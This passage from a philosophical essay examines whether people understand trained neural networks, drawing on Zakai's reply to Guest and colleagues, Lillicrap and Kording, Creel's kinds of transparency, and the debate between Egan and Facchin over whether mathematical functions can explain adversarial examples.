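Alon Zakai, a software engineer with a doctorate in neural computation, answered them on the kripken blog in June 2026. Zakai reports that their example is the double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Its equations take only a few lines, but its motion is chaotic. If an error in the starting angle grew tenfold every second, an error of a billionth of a degree would reach one degree after nine seconds. People still accept that physicists understand the double pendulum, and Zakai agrees.

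The reply refutes any argument that rests on surprise alone. But long-range predictions about a particular swing of the pendulum fail because nobody can measure its starting position exactly, and networks do not have this problem. A network's input is a list of numbers or tokens that anyone can copy exactly, so on a fully specified machine a second run gives the same output as the first.

Some global facts about the pendulum, on the other hand, are easy to derive. Suppose both arms are light rods of length 1 with equal weights at their ends, and someone releases them from rest with each arm 60 degrees from vertical. The weights start 0.5 and 1 below the pivot, so their heights add up to −1.5. For the lower arm to swing over the top, the heights would have to add up to at least −1, and for the upper arm, at least 1. Either would take more energy than the pendulum has, so neither arm ever swings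 over, however chaotic the motion. People who worry about a language model's worst outputs would like a similar argument about the model.

The comparison with databases is closer. Engineers who write database software understand it without knowing what records a company has stored. In a passage that Zakai quotes, Guest and colleagues accept a similar gap for networks, saying that we do not understand "the data compressed or stored" inside the model. But a database program can answer a question about all its records by going through every one, and nobody can do the same with a language model's outputs.

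### Zakai on the algorithms that training produces

Zakai's main objection relies on the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing a system: the task it performs, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. Zakai agrees that people know a network's task and its arithmetic, but says they do not know its algorithm.

A player who knows that an ordinary chess program looks only three moves ahead can prepare a threat that takes four. If the program instead relies entirely on memorised positions, the player can beat it by making unusual moves until the game reaches a position it has not stored. The player can't work out which plan will succeed just from knowing that the program plays chess or having the computer it runs on. People who train a network to play chess choose its arithmetic and supply examples of good moves, but they don't specify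 whether or how far it looks ahead.

In another passage that Zakai quotes, Guest and colleagues ask why someone who understands one unit should not also understand thousands of them. Zakai answers that many units together can do things that one cannot. For example, networks can play chess about as well as top human players, though a single unit can't work out which moves are legal. Zakai adds that networks running in a loop are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory.

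That shows that simple units don't guarantee a simple network, but not that any particular network is hard to understand. Python is Turing-complete too, and people understand many Python programs. Zakai acknowledges that a given network may be too small for a given algorithm, and that nobody knows whether training searches the whole space of algorithms or only a small part of it.

They also disagree about what networks can do. Zakai quotes Guest and colleagues as saying that networks "can only but provide correlations". If this means correlations between single inputs and the output, the small network f is a counterexample. It computes exclusive-or correctly, even though the output has zero correlation with x1 and with x2 when the four pairs of bits are equally likely. If "correlation" covers any dependence of outputs on inputs, every program that responds to its input provides correlations,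 and the claim excludes almost nothing. The claim is more plausible if it is about evidence and means that networks trained on records of the world learn which things occur together but not which cause which. But that would not explain how the networks turn an input into an output.

Guest and colleagues hold that only the stored data remains to be understood. Zakai replies that a chess network trained on more games than it could memorise must compress them, and that there are many ways to do so. One network might value a position by counting pieces, with 3 points for a knight and 5 for a rook, while another might look two moves ahead. Both could have learned from the same games and still choose different moves in a new position, so someone who knew all the training data would not know what the network does on other inputs.

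Zakai also describes a language model summarising a scene from a fantasy novel in which a soldier shouts at a man called Crevyzik to run. The model is unlikely to have seen this invented name in training, but it correctly reported that the soldier was urging Crevyzik to flee. It might do this by identifying which word is a name and treating it as a variable, like x in algebra. Zakai cites some evidence that language models process grammar in a general way, but says scientists don't yet know the details.

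### Unknown algorithms and unanswered questions

A person can know a network's algorithm or be able to answer global questions about its function, and can do either without the other. The algorithm is intensional (it concerns how the network computes its outputs), while global questions about outputs are extensional (they concern only what the outputs are).

| Network | Its algorithm | A global question about it |
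|---|---|---|
| The small network f on real numbers | Known | Answered: no output is above 1 |
| A network built from a formula with 300 variables | Known: it checks every clause | Possibly unanswered: does any setting of the bits give 1? |
| The collision-avoidance networks in the verification contest | Not needed for the answers | Answered for all 186 questions |
| A large language model | Mostly unknown | Usually unanswered: does any prompt produce a given text? |

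Learning the algorithm can still help answer global questions. For example, someone who learns that a chess program never searches more than three moves ahead can infer, without playing against it, that it will miss some longer threats.

Part of the dispute is about what "understanding" means. Zakai accepts Guest and colleagues' definition as valid, but thinks that scientists also use the word in other valid ways and that understanding comes in degrees. Zakai agrees with them that company heads may say "we don't understand it" as marketing, and that it is a mistake to infer from our ignorance that a network might be conscious.

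But they also disagree about a matter of fact. According to Zakai, Guest and colleagues hold that networks, like databases, only store data. If so, there would be little to discover about a network beyond its arithmetic and its data. Zakai cites studies in which researchers found that chess networks represent the board internally and compute quantities matching human ideas such as the values of the pieces. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that networks only store data, though they are far from fully explaining how any network chooses its moves.

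### The training code as the thing people understand

People disagreed about this before 2026. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) also started from the fact that people build networks, but reached a very different conclusion about the result. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand those lines. Lillicrap and Kording could inspect all of the trained network's millions of weights, but wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how such networks really work.

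Lillicrap and Kording think that meaningful understanding requires a compact description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well. Object recognition may be even harder to describe compactly, because much of what people know about objects is unrelated details, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the compressed networks.

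The training code is the more useful thing to have for building the next network, because an engineer can change the learning rule or the number of layers and try again. It is much less useful for understanding what one particular network does. The code, the data, the random starting weights and the machine together determine the trained weights, and so the outputs, but an engineer who has all four still has to run the training to find those weights.

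Many questions about a network can also be answered without a compact description of it. In most language models, for example, the causal mask is enough to show that later tokens can't affect earlier scores, even though nobody has a compact description of everything such a model does.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A program has functional transparency for people who know the algorithm it follows as a whole, and structural transparency for people who know how its code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and data used.

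The disagreement is partly about what counts as a network's algorithm. If it is the forward pass as written, anyone with the weights and the code has functional transparency, much as Guest and colleagues would say. If it is the shorter procedure that training produced, people mostly lack functional transparency, which is Zakai's complaint. Run transparency is a separate matter, because even the owner of a server may not know which other requests were in the batch when it produced a certain reply. Someone could have all three kinds of transparency for the 300-variable network and still be unable to answer a global question about it.

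### Explaining an ability by naming a function

We might be able to explain what a network does by naming the function it computes, even if we don't know the algorithm. Frances Egan defends this type of explanation in cognitive science and calls it function-theoretic. A function-theoretic explanation also has to show how computing the function gives the system some ability in its normal environment.

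One of Egan's examples is the ability to keep the eyes still. Our eyes jump quickly from one position to another and rest in between. In experiments, people could hold their eyes at arbitrary positions for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain probably has a memory of where the eyes are pointing. Sebastian Seung proposed that a network of neurons in the brainstem provides this memory by integration, adding up velocities over time to get a position. If the eyes move right at 200 degrees per second for 0.05 seconds, they have moved 10 degrees. If they then move 4 degrees left, the total is 6 degrees to the right, and the network stays in the state that represents that position until the next movement.

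In Seung's theory, the state of the whole network stores the position, rather than any single neuron or group of neurons. But Egan argues that "it's an integrator" already explains something before anyone knows how the neurons do it, because we understand integration independently of brains. The description makes sense of inputs and outputs that might otherwise look unrelated, and it predicts the response to untested movements. It also gives a standard of correctness, since an integrator that settles at 5 after movements of 10 degrees right and 4 left is wrong.

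Egan explains in *precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that a complete account names the function and also describes the algorithms and neural structures, along with the facts about the environment that make the function useful.

### Whether "whatever these weights compute" explains anything

Any network can be truthfully described as computing "whatever these weights compute", but this description is much less informative than "integrator". If a classifier labels a photograph of a wolf "dog" and someone asks why, answering that its weights compute a function whose value for this photograph is "dog" only repeats that it gave this label. The description also provides no standard of correctness, because every output counts as correct unless the hardware fails.

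No evidence could show that a network fails to compute whatever its weights compute. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan says that claims about which function a system computes may be only approximately true, and that researchers can revise them when they learn more about its behaviour or circuitry. Someone who calls a network an integrator might have to withdraw that claim after further tests.

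The best defence of the phrase comes from Egan's own chapter on function-theoretic explanation. Egan allows that researchers may start with a familiar function and revise it so much that they can describe the result only in terms specific to the task. Egan's example is Mitchell Marcus's 1980 model of how people process sentences, which added features to a standard parser to match what people do with language. Egan says the model's function can be specified only intensionally, through the way the model computes it. So an explanation can apparently use a function that has no name in mathematics. Egan also says that specifying a function by an algorithm lets researchers predict outputs far beyond the data they have observed. A file of weights lets them do this for every input, as long as they run the network.

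Running the network can also show what a particular output depended on. The small network f gives 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1), so its output for (1, 0) depended on x2 being 0. Similarly, one could cover the snow behind the wolf and see whether the label changes. If it does, "because of the snow" is a real explanation of that label. This test requires no knowledge of the network's algorithm or weights, so a customer with black-box access could run it.

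This defence shows that the weights support predictions and explanations one input at a time. But people can draw general conclusions from the word "integrator" without running the network. For example, the order of any two movements can't affect the result, so moving 10 degrees right and then 4 left must have the same result as moving 4 left and then 10 right. No such conclusion follows from "whatever these weights compute". Marcus's model is also more informative than a file of weights, because each addition to the parser corresponds to an observed feature of human language.

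The target function is a better candidate for this kind of explanation. "The probability of each possible next token in human-written text" describes a function without mentioning any weights. This description helps explain why a language model can finish a nursery rhyme, but not why it makes errors. Egan explains errors as malfunctions, as when the hand overshoots a cup because the brain miscalculated the distance, but a classifier can label a wolf as a dog even when all its arithmetic is correct.

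### Facchin's objection from adversarial examples

The philosopher Marco Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, uses adversarial examples to argue that mathematical functions explain less than Egan thinks. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people see no difference, but that a network misclassifies with high confidence. Changing a single pixel can be enough.

Facchin says we already know which function a classifier computes. The classifier takes a list of numbers describing a picture and gives a probability for each label, which is what people build it to do. Yet nobody predicted adversarial examples from this description, and their discovery in 2013 came as a surprise.

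Facchin also argues that a function explains errors only if the errors vary systematically with the function's values. For example, the further away the brain calculates the cup to be, the more the hand overshoots. Adversarial examples don't seem to follow such a pattern, because two classifiers can make the same error while the numbers inside them differ. A picture altered to fool one classifier will often fool another in the same way, even if the second has different weights, a different number of layers and different training pictures.

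Researchers have instead proposed explanations that refer to what the pictures show. Ilyas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that classifiers rely on features that usually indicate the right label but can become misleading when a picture is slightly altered. In the same year, Zhou and Firestone reported that people could guess, far more often than by chance, which label a machine would give to an altered picture. They suggested that networks fail to distinguish looking like a thing from appearing to really be that thing. A plush toy, for instance, can look like a tiger without appearing to be a real one. Egan treats talk about what a system represents in the world as a "gloss", a useful but optional commentary on the mathematical account. Facchin concludes that explaining adversarial examples requires such talk.

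The weak point in this argument is the premise that we already know the classifier's function. "A probability for each label, given a picture" describes every classifier with those labels, including one that gives all of them the same probability for every picture. The target function is more specific, but it gives the altered picture the same label as the original, so it doesn't predict the error either. Only the computed function contains the error, and whether a tiny change can flip a label depends on that function as a whole. The surprise in 2013 shows only that nobody had answered that question, so knowing the computed function might still have helped.

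Facchin's point that one altered picture can fool many networks is harder to answer. Networks with different weights can compute the same function, so two classifiers with different weights can make the same error on the altered picture. But this does not explain why training so often leads to the same error.

Part of the explanation may be mathematical. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014 that many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a network's output because networks behave almost like weighted sums. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising each pixel by 0.01 where its weight is positive, and lowering it by 0.01 where its weight is negative, raises the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. They also argued that networks trained for the same task learn similar weightings, so the same alteration works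 on several of them. This explanation doesn't involve what the images show, but it fits badly with cases in which changing a single pixel is enough to change the network's answer.

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir reports that Egan has replied to another of Facchin's objections. Facchin points out that a device that adds numbers from 1 to 9 can also be read as computing a function on US presidents. When it adds 7 and 9 to get 16, it takes Jackson and Harrison, the seventh and ninth presidents, to Lincoln, the sixteenth. In her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan dismisses such readings because they explain nothing, whereas a good choice of function describes the causal organisation behind an ability. Shagrir objects that the same electronic gate can compute "or" or "and" depending on which voltage stands for "true", and that the "or" reading might explain the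 movements of one robot arm while the "and" reading explains those of another.

Egan could answer the argument from adversarial examples with a point from a different debate. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan says that a claim about what a structure represents can serve as a placeholder in an unfinished theory until researchers have described the structures and processes involved. Talk of misleading features in pictures might be such a placeholder. Facchin rejects this answer, arguing that we already have the classifier's function, so there is nothing to wait for. But we have only a class of functions, a target function and a file of weights, so the theory of the classifier may well be unfinished. To be convincing, Egan's answer would need a description of the computed functions that explains why different networks make the same errors, without mentioning what the pictures show.
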